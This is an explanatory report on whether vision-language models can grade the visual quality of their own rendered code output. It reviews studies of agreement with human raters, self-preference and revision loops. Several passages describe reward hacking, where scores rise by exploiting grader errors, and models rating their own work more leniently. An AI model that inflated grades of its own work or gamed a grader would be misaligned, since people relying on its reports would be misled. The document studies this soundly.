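# Can a model be trusted to grade the visual quality of its own rendered output?

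## What does it mean for a model to grade its own rendered output?

Language models now write code for a good deal of visual work, including web pages, vector drawings in the SVG format and 3D scenes in the modelling program Blender. A browser or graphics program runs the code and produces the render, which is a picture, or a video if the work moves. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can then give the render a mark out of ten. If the same model wrote the code, it is grading its own work. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) describes the closed loop of rendering and revising as the feature that separates current systems from every earlier generation. It also names reward hacking as the central obstacle, where scores rise because the output exploits the grader's errors, while the work gets no better.

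How far anyone can rely on such a mark is hard to say in general, partly because people use it for quite different jobs.

### A pricing page in the visual loop

In an invented example, the owner of a small accounting tool asks a model for a pricing page with three plans, the middle one highlighted, and a switch from monthly to yearly billing that takes 20 percent off. The model, acting as generator, writes the page and a short script. A browser loads the file and saves a screenshot. The model then acts as grader. It receives the screenshot and the original request, and returns a score of 6 out of 10 with a critique: the button on the third card runs past the card's edge, and the highlight on the middle plan is too faint. A grader that gives written feedback as well as a score is called a critic. As generator again, the model moves the button and darkens the highlight. The second screenshot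 gets an 8, the score at which the loop was set to stop. When the owner opens the page, the billing switch does not work.

Working systems add more parts to this cycle. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) splits the work among a generator, a renderer, a visual critic, a code critic that turns the visual critic's complaints into code changes, an improver and an evaluator, and it returns the best version it produced. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a loop in which a separate Claude agent operated the live page in a browser, took screenshots and scored the page on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could last four hours. *LL3M* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar cycle for 3D objects. A critic agent lists faults in Blender renders,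 such as chair legs that do not touch the seat, and a verification agent checks that the coding agent has fixed them.

None of this happens unless someone sets it up. *AnimWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild animated web pages from video, includes a log of the coding agent Codex rebuilding one page. Given only the video, Codex submitted its first version without viewing it. With render feedback turned on, it recorded its page, extracted frames, compared them with the reference and revised the code, repeating these steps before submitting the page.

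### Four uses of a grade

In the pricing example, the grade helped to find defects (the overflowing button), choose between versions (the second over the first) and decide when the work was finished (the threshold of 8). If a developer had then updated the model's weights so that it wrote more pages like those that score 8, the grade would also have served as a training reward. These uses require different things of the grader.

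When a model reports a defect, it points to one place on the page, where a person can check the claim. A missed defect stays on the page, and a false alarm prompts an unnecessary edit that may break something else. To choose between versions, the model only has to rank them correctly. This choice matters in practice because the engineer at Anthropic regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

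To decide whether its work is finished, a model must also judge how good a draft is in absolute terms. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for 3D modelling through code, a model receives its previous script and four renders of the object from different sides, and must either accept the result or write a corrected script. It makes this decision without comparing drafts. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) gives a reason to treat ranking drafts and deciding whether one is finished as separate uses. The study turned each judge's single score into a calibrated range of plausible scores. The ranges covered about 40 percent of the scale for aesthetics and natural images and about 70 percent for charts and mathematical reasoning, and they could be that wide even when the judge ranked the responses correctly.

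A grader can also spot a defect and still get the verdict wrong. In early runs at Anthropic, the Claude grader identified real problems, then concluded that they were minor and approved the work.

A grade used as a training reward has to stay accurate as the generator drifts towards whatever scores well. In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained web-coding models on a VLM's score of three screenshots per page, with a score of zero if any screenshot was invalid. They also used this score to select revisions, accepting one only if it beat the best score so far.

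### Four senses of "the same model"

"The same model" can mean several things. In the closest case, the model generates and grades the pricing page in a single conversation, so when it grades, it can see the whole history, including its reasons for each choice. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate a code patch as more correct when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presents the same patch in a new conversation.

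A fresh conversation with the same weights removes the history but leaves the training unchanged. It is uncertain how much this helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts and had models review them. Review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent in the original session, which is no significant difference. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of complaints that were correct. This is weak evidence either way because the paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, the records of the same-model sessions lack the raw model output, and only the reviewer in the original session had the original request.

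Grading by a different model from the same family, meaning one with a common developer or line of training, is a looser case. As a rough guide from text, *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how far judges favour student models trained on the output of a generator related to the judge. This favour averaged 23.6 percent when judge and generator were the same model, 8.9 percent when they were different models from one series within a family, and 2.8 percent when they came from different series of the same family. A "separate" grader may therefore still be related to the model it grades. The critic that Li and colleagues used was a large Qwen2.5 model, and one of the two models it trained was a small Qwen2.5 model.

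The last sense applies to unified multimodal models, which are single networks that both generate and interpret images. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, study models whose interpreting branch scores the generating branch's output. The interpreting branch can do this before the image is converted to pixels, by reading the network's internal representation. If the two branches share trainable weights, a single training update can change both the images and how they are scored.

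### What the score contains

Visual quality includes fidelity to the request, such as showing three plans with the middle one highlighted. It also includes appearance, which covers spacing, colour, type and whether the page looks coherent. A third part is correctness that a picture may not show, such as whether the switch works and whether a plan at 10 dollars a month comes to 96 dollars a year after the discount. Checking the request settles most questions of fidelity, and clicking the switch shows whether it works, but the only authority on appearance is the judgement of informed people. "True quality" below means that judgement, or a measured fact where one exists.

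A high mark for the first two parts can hide a zero for the third. When the engineer at Anthropic had a single agent build a video game maker, the characters appeared on screen but nothing responded to input, because of a broken connection in the code that wasn't visible in the rendered output. The dead switch on the pricing page is a similar failure, since it renders properly and looks finished but doesn't meet a stated requirement.

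A simple equation helps to keep the grader's errors apart:

s = q + b + e

Here s is the score, q is the true quality, b is the grader's systematic bias towards marking this kind of work too high or too low, and e is random noise that varies between gradings and averages zero. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version for text judges that adds terms for the task and for chance variation in the answers.

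Averaging repeated gradings of the same page reduces the noise but leaves the grader's habitual error, b, unchanged. If the noise in each grading is independent and has a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n gradings is q + b plus noise with a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose the pricing page deserves a 5, the grader habitually adds 2, and σ is 1. One grading lands near 7, give or take 1. The mean of 25 gradings lands near 7, give or take 0.2, which is still about 2 points too high.

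Both terms can be large. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two text answers was better, and on average 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-trial result with 95 percent probability. The test was deliberately hard because the answers were close in quality. Yagubyan also shuffled their order between trials, so some of the flips may come from a preference for whichever answer came first. For pictures, *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) had models rank the same image pairs three times. For overall preference, Claude's ranking changed on 1.27 percent of pairs and Gemini's on 10.48 percent. A low figure means that e is small, but it isn't evidence about b, since a grader can repeat the same mistake every time.

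For b, Zhu and colleagues found that on one text benchmark, with a single judge and a single answer per question, fixed differences between judges accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in the final score. Averaging over several judges cancels those differences, but it cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, which looks like quality in the final score.

The bias can vary from page to page. When a grader compares two versions, any b common to both cancels out. A grader that adds 2 to the score of everything it made will therefore still pick the better of its own two drafts, noise aside, but its inflated scores will still stop the loop too early. If it overrates colour gradients and the revision adds one, b goes up but q does not, and the grader can pick the worse draft.

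Trust in a grader then depends on three properties that people can test. The first is agreement with people, measured by having both judge the same renders and counting how often they prefer the same one. Agreement falls when b or e is large relative to the real differences in q. The second is that the grader doesn't favour its own work. To test this, several graders score the output of several generators, and the experimenter checks whether b is higher when a model grades its own output. The third is robustness, tested by letting a generator optimise for the score and checking whether an independent measure of q rises too. A grader that passes one test may fail another. For example, it may agree well with people on ordinary pages but fail on pages from a generator trained to raise its score.

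### Why self-grading might work, and why it might not

The main argument for self-grading is that judging is often easier than making. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) explain that a writer has to search a vast space of possible stories for a good one, while a judge only has to reduce a finished story to a verdict. To make this claim testable, they define G as the average quality of a single draft from a model, and V(N) as the average quality of the draft that the same model picks as the best of N. There is a generation-verification gap if V(N) > G for some N. *Mind the Gap* (2024) had earlier defined such a gap for any generator and verifier, with self-grading as the case where both are the same model.

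Motwani and colleagues found the gap in two small Qwen3 models writing short fiction. The self-chosen story beat a single draft more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and the advantage grew with N and was larger for the bigger model. The referee was another language model, GPT-5.2, so any preference it shared with the Qwen models would count as quality. The definition is also easy to meet, because a model only has to choose among its own drafts better than chance. Meeting it supports one of the four uses but doesn't show whether the model can judge when a draft is good enough.

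Rendering also gives the grader evidence that the generator lacked. The generator wrote the pricing page as code, and no line of that code shows that the button overflows its card, but the screenshot does. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists such evidence among the reasons a model with fixed weights can check work better than it produces it, along with a narrower task, competing drafts that expose disagreements, and checks learned from past failures. But *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites work in which this advantage is fragile when the verifier is imperfect, and other work in which models generate better than they verify.

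The main argument against self-grading is that a model may have the same blind spots when it grades a page as when it writes one. If it treats pale grey text on white as readable when writing the page, it may well do so again when grading it. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that if a generator gets 20 pages in 100 wrong and its grader cannot recognise half of those errors, about ten pages will stay bad despite the grader's feedback. The paper expects this number to be larger when the generator and grader come from the same model family, because an error that looks right to one will tend to look right to the other.

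Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, apply the objection to vision in particular. Substituting a solution back into an equation is a different and easier task than solving it. Visual questions "do not automatically inherit this advantage", they write, because checking a claim about an image may mean finding the same detail again. They tested six small open-weight VLMs on medical images, in fresh conversations and with the author of each answer hidden. The models accepted 71.0 percent of wrong answers on average, and each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Medical images are a hard case, because five of the VLMs accepted wrong answers less often on general images, by 22 to 34 percentage points. Scans also differ from renders in that the model did not make the scan and has no code to compare it with.

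Both arguments can be true of the same model. It may reliably pick the better of two pricing pages but never notice a fault that both contain. How useful its grade is then depends on how many of the important faults it never notices.

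## How closely do model graders agree with people about visual quality?

Researchers can't directly count the faults a grader misses, but they can compare its verdicts with people's. The studies below did this under fairly favourable conditions, because no generator had optimised the pages and images to score well with the grader. Most of the pages and images also came from models other than the grader, so the studies leave open whether a model favours its own output. Even under favourable conditions, the reported figures range from a rank correlation of 0.33 to agreement on 96 percent of cases, and the grader's ability explains only part of that spread.

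### Scores, choices and checklists

There are three common ways to ask for a grade. A single score rates one page by itself, for example 7 out of 10 for layout. In a pairwise choice, the grader sees two pages and names the better one. A rubric checklist turns the design request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pricing page has three plans and whether the middle one stands out. The page's score is the share of questions it passes.

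For pairwise choices, the natural measure is the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs where the model and people pick the same winner. Random guessing would agree about 50 percent of the time if ties are left out. For single scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their rank order. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

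Kendall's correlation is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs that the model and the person put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a correlation of τ means they agree on (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs, so at 0.6 they agree on 80 percent. A checklist works with either method, because its pass rate can be used as a score or to choose the better of two pages.

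People also disagree with one another. A grader that matches an expert on 70 percent of pairs is doing well if two experts match on 72 percent, but badly if they match on 95 percent. Agreement between people is a rough upper limit for a grader, though one of the studies below shows that a grader can exceed it.

### Pages by two different models

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from 10,501 requests made on WebDev Arena, a site where people vote between web pages that two models built for the same request. Removing vague requests and pages that did not run left 654 pairs. Experts with a background in software engineering labelled each pair as a win for one side or a tie. To keep the labels consistent, they used a rubric tree, a hierarchy of yes-or-no tests that covers what the user wanted, how the page looks and how it behaves.

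The best grader, GPT-4.1, was given the code and a screenshot of both pages and agreed with the experts on 70.34 percent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.18 percent, and humans reached 84.56 percent. Larger models clustered around 70 percent, so extra size no longer helped, at least among models from early to mid 2025. With three possible labels, a grader that always picked the more frequent winner would have scored 42 percent.

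Agreement fell by more than 8 percentage points on average when the models rated each page separately on several five-point scales, with the higher total winning, instead of comparing the pages directly. GPT-4.1 dropped to 60.86 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 65.75 to 50.31 percent. The calibration study of VLM judges found the same gap between ranking and scoring. A loop that stops when a page scores 8 relies on this kind of separate score.

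A checklist, in the form of a rubric tree, recovered some of the loss when models graded pages one at a time. GPT-4.1 reached 65.0 percent with it, and DeepSeek-V3 rose from 59.94 to 66.3 percent. In pairwise choices, however, models did about as well without the checklist, when Li and colleagues simply asked which page was better.

The rubric raised agreement between people far more. Two experts agreed on 65.0 percent of 100 trial pairs without it and on 92.0 percent of 50 pairs with it. Most of their disagreement was about what counts as a tie, since they agreed on 91.3 percent of pairs even without the rubric when ties were excluded. The 14-point gap is therefore between GPT-4.1 and people who share a detailed definition of quality. It may not hold for people without such a definition, since the experts agreed with the original voters, who had none, on 53.0 percent of the trial pairs,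 or 77.4 percent without ties.

Page order also influenced the graders. When asked directly for a preference, GPT-4.1 kept its verdict on 83.3 percent of pairs after the two pages swapped places. On almost all the others, it chose whichever page came second. Ties were no more common among these pairs than wins or losses, so near-ties don't seem to explain the pattern. A loop that always shows the new draft second would therefore accept some revisions because of their position.

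### Letting the grader click

Li and colleagues tested whether a grader does better when it can operate the page, since a screenshot cannot show whether the billing switch works. In their pipeline, a planner wrote test cases, the agent UI-TARS-1.5 carried them out in a browser, and a summariser turned the results into a grade. The pipeline agreed with the experts on 60.55 percent of pairs, about the same as GPT-4.1 when it gave single scores without operating the page.

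A separate set of 502 small tests, each checking whether a page can do one specific thing, helps to explain the poor result. The clicking agent was right 75.1 percent of the time, as was GPT-4.1, which only read the code, but they made different mistakes. When the agent reported that a feature worked, it was correct 82.4 percent of the time, against 72.1 percent for GPT-4.1. But the agent confirmed only 70.3 percent of the working features, against 90.0 percent for GPT-4.1, because it sometimes failed to navigate the page and treated that failure as a fault in the page. GPT-4.1 tended to accept code that looked relevant without knowing whether it ran properly.

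Combining the two raised agreement on the main benchmark by just over one point. Clicking also could not prevent some grading errors. One requirement called for a star rating labelled "Demonstration". Human evaluators passed a page that labelled the same rating "Presentation", but both kinds of grader failed it, even though the instructions told them to accept equivalents.

### Code, pictures or both

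Screenshots added surprisingly little to the graders' agreement with people in WebDevJudge. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 70.34 percent of pairs when it had both the code and the screenshot, 69.57 percent with the code alone, and 60.55 percent with the screenshot alone. Claude Sonnet 4 also did better with the code alone (67.58 percent) than with the screenshot alone (59.48 percent). The critic in many visual loops scores only a render, which is closest to the screenshot-only condition. Agreement in that condition may have been lower partly because Li and colleagues supplied only the opening view of each page, which shows little of a game or an app.

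Agreement improves more when the grader gets better pictures. *ArtifactsBench* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) took three screenshots of each piece of work, before, during and after a scripted interaction. It also gave the grader the request, the generator's full answer and a ten-item checklist written for that task, with each item worth up to ten points. To validate this set-up, front-end engineers independently scored the output of six models on 280 requests without seeing the grader's scores, and the median of their scores served as the human verdict. The six models gave 15 pairs per request, and agreement was the share of pairs that the grader and the engineers put in the same order.

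Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the engineers on 79.06 percent of pairs without screenshots, 87.10 percent with one, and 90.95 percent with three. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, agreement was 81.74 percent, so most of the gain came from seeing the page. When they gave the model only the screenshots, without the generator's answer, agreement fell to 74.94 percent. For the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-72B, three screenshots raised agreement from 61.80 to 71.34 percent.

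The third study to make this comparison concerns motion. In *WebVR*, Dai, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked models to rebuild web pages from screen recordings. Each page has its own checklist of 32 to 248 yes-or-no items, each about one visible property, and the grader marks them all in one pass. On 50 sampled cases, five interface designers chose the page that better matched the reference video. Three graders then judged the same cases from the code, from a video of the rebuilt page, or from both.

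With the checklist, the graders agreed with the designers an average of 79.3 percent of the time when given only video, 76.7 percent when given only code and 86.7 percent when given both. Dai and colleagues take the first two figures as a sign that the render reflects the user's experience better than the code does. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference amounts to only four of the 150 verdicts that three graders gave on 50 cases. One of the three, Gemini 3 Flash, also agreed with the designers more often from code (76 percent) than from video (68 percent).

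The stronger argument for looking at the render is that a grader with only the code may give a high score to a page whose errors leave the screen blank, as Dai and colleagues warn. Any person would notice the blank screen at once, and a model with a screenshot should too.

Without the checklist, average agreement fell to between 59.3 and 66.7 percent, and the scores became higher and closer together, which made good and mediocre pages hard to separate. The best combination, Kimi K2.5 with code, video and checklist, agreed with the designers in 48 of 50 cases, or 96 percent. Dai and colleagues cite this figure in their abstract, but it is the highest of nine combinations, and a sample this small is statistically compatible with a true rate from about 87 to 99 percent. Kimi K2.5 also came first in the benchmark that it graded, so self-preference may have affected the ranking too.

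### Weak and strong correlations

*WebMMU* (2025) reports much lower agreement. In one of its tasks, models turn a sketch or mockup of a website into code, and GPT-4o rates the rendered result against the original on a scale of 1 to 5. PhD students and researchers also scored 100 examples. The Spearman correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.39 for layout, 0.33 for spacing, 0.46 for alignment and 0.43 overall. If the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, the overall correlation would mean that GPT-4o and the human graders agreed on which of two results was better in roughly 65 percent of pairs.

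The same grader did well on the benchmark's other tasks. It matched people on 89 percent of answers to questions about web pages, and experts confirmed 91 percent of its assessments of code edits. *WebMMU* attributes the weaker result for mockups to the subjectivity of the task. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't report how closely two people agree when they score the same pages, which is how to test it. Subjectivity is also an odd explanation for the result on spacing, which had the lowest rank correlation of the three, because checking whether a gap in the page matches the gap in the mockup is close to measurement.

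*ProductWebGen* (Liu, Kou and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between people as well as between people and the grader. In its benchmark, models generate a web page that advertises a product and includes several new images of it. The graders were models that had not generated any of the pages, which was meant to avoid self-preference. Twenty experts in website design also evaluated 100 samples each. A VLM scored design quality from 0 to 10 using a screenshot. For these scores, the Spearman correlation was 0.74 between grader and expert and 0.75 between two experts. The Kendall correlations were 0.61 and 0.65, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 80 and 82 percent of pairs in the same order.

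The results were similar on the other measures. The grader's rank correlation with experts was 0.79 on whether the generated images followed the instructions, compared with 0.84 between experts. The two figures were 0.75 and 0.74 on whether the page followed its instructions, and 0.86 and 0.77 on the appeal of the content.

A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other because each expert's scores contain noise. If every expert's score is the true quality plus an independent error of the same typical size, and two experts correlate at r, a grader that reported the true quality exactly would correlate with each expert at √r, which is higher than r. The Pearson correlation between experts on design quality was 0.73, so such a grader could reach about 0.85. The actual grader reached 0.72, which makes it about as good a judge of design as one more expert, with clear room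 for improvement. On content appeal, it reached 0.88, about the same as the equivalent limit of 0.87. However, content appeal covers promotional language, customer reviews and after-sales details, most of which a model can assess by reading.

### Why the figures differ

WebDevJudge and ArtifactsBench both used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader. It agreed with people on 65.75 percent of pairs in WebDevJudge and 90.95 percent in ArtifactsBench. Because the model was the same, the 25-point gap must come mainly from differences between the tests.

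Ties account for some of the gap. In WebDevJudge, 109 of the 654 pairs were ties, so a grader that always names a winner cannot score above 83 percent. If Gemini never declared a tie, its score of 65.75 percent would mean it agreed with people on 79 percent of the pairs that had a winner. This assumption is the most favorable to Gemini, and it closes about half of the gap.

The human verdict also differs, since ArtifactsBench uses the median of several engineers' scores, which smooths out individual quirks and gives the grader a more consistent target. ArtifactsBench also gave graders three screenshots and a tailored checklist, whereas the pairwise graders in WebDevJudge had one opening view and general criteria. Better evidence seems to help strong graders most, since the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored only 71.34 percent in ArtifactsBench, compared with 66.36 percent in WebDevJudge.

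The range of quality among the samples probably matters most for anyone applying these results to a revision loop, because a polished page is easy to rank above a broken one. Zhang and colleagues compared six models of different strength, and the generators in ProductWebGen included open models that followed 40 percent of the page instructions and commercial ones that followed more than 80 percent. If the experts saw samples from across that range, high correlations were to be expected. Liu and colleagues may also have benefited from using product pages, a familiar format with fairly settled conventions. The WebMMU mockups, by contrast, required a 2024 model to make fine spatial comparisons.

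The ranking of models in ArtifactsBench matches the public vote on WebDev Arena with 94.4 percent consistency, but this figure doesn't measure how well the grader judges individual pages. The ranking averages over 1,825 tasks, so random errors on individual pages largely cancel out. A model grading its own output in a loop has to judge one page at a time, without the benefit of that averaging.

### Generated images

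For images, an overall score can hide large differences between aspects. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) collected pairs of pictures from 14 open image generators. More than 40 AI researchers rated the pairs, with only one person rating each pair. They compared the images on overall quality and six attributes, using a five-step scale that ran from the first image being much better to the second being much better. The model graders were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results describe graders of that time.

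GPT-4o, the best of the general models, came closest to people on whether the requested objects were present (Pearson correlation 0.50) and how they were arranged (0.47). It did worse on anatomy (0.40), beauty (0.38), visual artifacts (0.35) and style (0.34). As a rough ceiling, Parthasarathy and colleagues had college students rate a subset, and their ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute. Cohen's kappa, which measures exact agreement beyond chance, was between 0.34 and 0.70 for the two groups of people, but never above 0.23 for GPT-4o and people. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that models align well with people on overall quality, but GPT-4o's correlation of 0.46 and kappa of 0.18 on that measure support a more modest claim.

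People and models also seemed to weigh the attributes differently. In the human ratings, overall preference was closely tied to beauty and had little to do with whether the requested objects were present. Claude's overall verdict, however, was closely tied to the presence of those objects. A loop that uses such a grader could keep adding the things a prompt mentions and neglect what makes people like a picture.

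To study single attributes under controlled conditions, Parthasarathy and colleagues built four simpler tests with known answers. One test, on anatomy, used renders of a posed 3D human body, half of them with joints bent further than a skeleton allows.

| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
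| Are the objects in the stated positions? | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Is the picture in the stated style? | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |
| How beautiful is it? (correlation with the reference score) | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.85 |

On anatomy, the general models did no better than guessing. They tended to reject energetic but possible poses, such as a person kicking a football. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first produced reasonable angles but didn't improve their verdicts, so they had less trouble seeing the limbs than judging which poses are possible. Fine-tuning brought models close to people on position and style but barely helped with anatomy. The beauty row should be read with caution because its reference score came from another model, AesExpert. The fine-tuned model's 0.85 shows that it learned to imitate AesExpert, which a human evaluator had no reason to do.

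The anatomy pictures were renders of a 3D body, much like the renders a model checks after building a figure in Blender. Newer graders may well do better on anatomy, but a high agreement rate on overall quality isn't enough to show that, because the 2024 models could rate whole pictures moderately well while guessing on anatomy.

### What 70 percent agreement means in a revision loop

The best graders in WebDevJudge are right on about 70 percent of pairs. If a loop uses such a grader and keeps a revision only when the grader picks it over the previous version, the share of kept revisions that are real improvements depends on the share of all revisions that are improvements. This ignores ties and assumes the grader is equally reliable whether a revision made the page better or worse.

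If 50 of 100 revisions improve the page and 50 make it worse, and the grader keeps 35 of the good ones and 15 of the bad ones, then 70 percent of the kept revisions are improvements. Once the obvious faults are gone, it is plausible that only one revision in five is an improvement. At the same rates, the grader would keep 14 of the 20 good revisions and 24 of the 80 bad ones, so only 14 of the 38 kept revisions, or about 37 percent, would be better than what they replaced.

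In general, if a share p of revisions are improvements and the grader is right with probability a, the share of kept revisions that are better is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

A revision that the grader keeps is more likely to help than to harm only when p is greater than 1 − a. For a grader that is right 70 percent of the time, this means more than 30 percent of revisions must be improvements. The filter is still useful below that point, since 37 percent of the revisions it keeps are improvements, compared with 20 percent if the loop accepted everything. But if good and bad changes are about equally large, leaving the page alone would be better still. A grader at the human level of 84.56 percent would raise the 37 percent to 58.

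The 70 percent figure is probably too high for comparing successive drafts of one page. Li and colleagues compared pages by two different models, which can differ in layout, colours and features. Successive drafts are nearly identical, and the second draft of the pricing page only moves a button and darkens a highlight. Small differences are harder to judge, and Dai and colleagues found that graders with only a video struggled to separate the stronger models' pages. If accuracy on successive drafts is 60 percent and one revision in five is an improvement, about 27 percent of the revisions the loop keeps are better than the versions they replace.

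## Does the work improve when the model looks at it and revises?

A visual loop helps only if a fair share of its revisions improve the page, and agreement rates don't measure how often they do. The most detailed figures on revision come from *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, in which Hannah Sansford and colleagues at Amazon put 600 web page requests through three rounds of criticism and rewriting. The average score rose in every round, but it is less clear how much of the rise a person looking at the pages would have noticed.

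### Three rounds on 600 web pages

The requests came from WebDev Arena, the voting site that also supplied the pages for WebDevJudge. For each request, the loop ran as follows:

1. The generator writes an HTML page, a browser renders it, and an evaluator scores it.
2. A visual critic looks at the request and the screenshot, without the code, and lists problems with layout, spacing, colour, missing elements and so on.
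3. A code critic reads the code together with the visual critique and turns the complaints into recommended code changes.
4. An improver rewrites the whole page.
5. The evaluator scores the new page. If the score is at least as high as the best so far, the new page becomes the best version.

Steps 2 to 5 ran three times, and the loop then returned the best version, choosing the newer page in a tie. Each round started from the latest page, even when that page had scored worse than the one before it.

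The evaluator gave four scores from 1 to 10. It used the screenshot to score how well the page met the request and how good it looked. It used the code to score how well the page met the request and how well the code was written. The overall score was the unweighted average of the four.

Sansford and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the visual critic throughout. They paired it with three generators: Sonnet 4.5 itself, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Each generator also acted as the code critic for its own pages.

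| Generator | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.236 | 5.558 | 5.642 | 5.690 | 6.165 (+17.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.436 | 7.706 | 7.820 | 7.862 | 8.160 (+9.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.584 | 7.958 | 8.021 | 8.048 | 8.402 (+10.8%) |

In the last row, Sonnet 4.5 wrote the pages and both critiques. Its average score rose by 0.46 points over three rounds. The second and third rounds contributed 0.09 of those points and used about 94,000 more tokens per page, compared with about 6,400 for the first draft.

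It is unclear whether the last row is a case of self-grading, because Sansford and colleagues describe the evaluator only as "a VLM". If it was Sonnet 4.5, the same model wrote, criticised and scored the pages. The rise in score is better evidence if the evaluator was a different developer's model.

### Where the gain came from

To find out what the critiques contributed, Sansford and colleagues asked the Qwen model to improve its first draft without a critique or a screenshot. The score rose by only 1.5 percent, compared with 6.2 percent in the first round of the loop. The 17.8 percent gain in the table is not a fair comparison because it reflects the best of four versions rather than a single rewrite.

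That is still a clear advantage for the critique. However, the visual critique came from Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model than the one revising, so the result mainly shows that a weak model benefits from a strong model's comments. Sansford and colleagues report no such control for Sonnet 4.5 revising its own pages, so some of its 4.9 percent gain in the first round might have come from a second attempt at the code rather than from seeing the rendered page.

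The separate marks make this more plausible. The two marks based on the screenshot account for 87 percent of the Qwen model's gain after three rounds, but only a third of Sonnet 4.5's. Sonnet 4.5's mark for meeting the request rose from 7.346 to 8.129 when the evaluator read the code, but only from 8.106 to 8.288 when it looked at the screenshot. Most of the apparent visual self-improvement in the last row therefore comes from marks the evaluator gave without seeing the page.

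The Qwen pages' code quality score also fell slightly, from 4.923 to 4.764, while their overall score rose. Sansford and colleagues point to their own prompt, in which they told the code critic to put visible problems ahead of code quality.

The prompts also required the generator to make all content visible in a single screenshot, avoid pop-ups, and show the effects of any interactive element on the page at once. The pricing page with its billing switch would fit these instructions poorly, because the monthly and yearly prices are supposed to replace each other. Gains on pages built for a single screenshot may not carry over to pages that people have to interact with.

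### Whether people would agree

Sansford and colleagues checked the evaluator against people, using 200 pairs of pages from WebDev Arena for which voters had a clear favourite. The evaluator scored the favourite higher in 69.5 percent of pairs, scored it lower in 22 percent and gave both pages the same score in 8.5 percent. Excluding ties, it agreed with the voters 76 percent of the time.

A simpler evaluator that gave one overall mark agreed with the voters on 48.5 percent of pairs, disagreed on 23 percent and scored the rest as ties, so it matched their choice in 68 percent of the pairs where it picked a winner. The four-mark version agreed with the voters far more often, mainly because it produced fewer ties, but it disagreed with them almost as often as the simpler one did.

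The 76 percent accuracy is respectable, but it was measured on pairs of pages by different models. No person compared a first draft with its revision, which is the comparison the reported gains depend on. The revisions also had an advantage that competing pages on WebDev Arena did not, because the visual critic and the evaluator were both instructed to consider layout, colour and typography. Following the critique may therefore increase the evaluator's bias, b, as well as the true quality, q. *WebGen-V Bench* (2025) ties critique and evaluation even more closely by using the same metrics to give feedback on each section of a page and to measure whether the revision worked.

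### Why the best version looks better than it is

The best versions of Sonnet 4.5's pages scored 8.402 on average, compared with 8.048 for the third round. Some of this difference is probably real, since the last version of a page isn't always the best. But the loop used the same scores to choose the best version and to report how good it was, which inflates the result.

Suppose four versions of a page are equally good and the evaluator's scores differ only because of noise. The loop will pick the version with the highest score, then report that score as the page's quality. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, the highest of four scores will on average be about 1.03σ above their mean.

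For Sonnet 4.5, the four versions averaged 7.90, and the best scored 0.50 above that. Noise of 0.49 points in each score would produce this gap even if the versions were equally good. That much noise is quite possible. If the four marks averaged into each score varied independently by one point, the score would vary by half a point. Sansford and colleagues don't report scoring any page twice, so the actual noise is unknown.

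The versions surely differ somewhat, so part of the gap is real. Assume that true quality and noise are independent, that both follow a bell curve, and that the evaluator's bias is the same for every version of a page. The expected real gain from choosing the best version is then

real gain = apparent gain × var(q) / (var(q) + var(e))

Here var(q) is the variance in true quality between versions of the same page, and var(e) is the variance of the noise. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality. If quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real, or 0.25 of the 0.50 points. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the quality, only a fifth is real, or 0.10 points.

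Choosing the highest-scoring version is still sensible under these assumptions, because on average it is at least as good as a version picked at random. But its score is not a reliable measure of the improvement, because a version can win partly by luck. Scoring the chosen page again would remove the advantage from luck, but not any bias in the grader.

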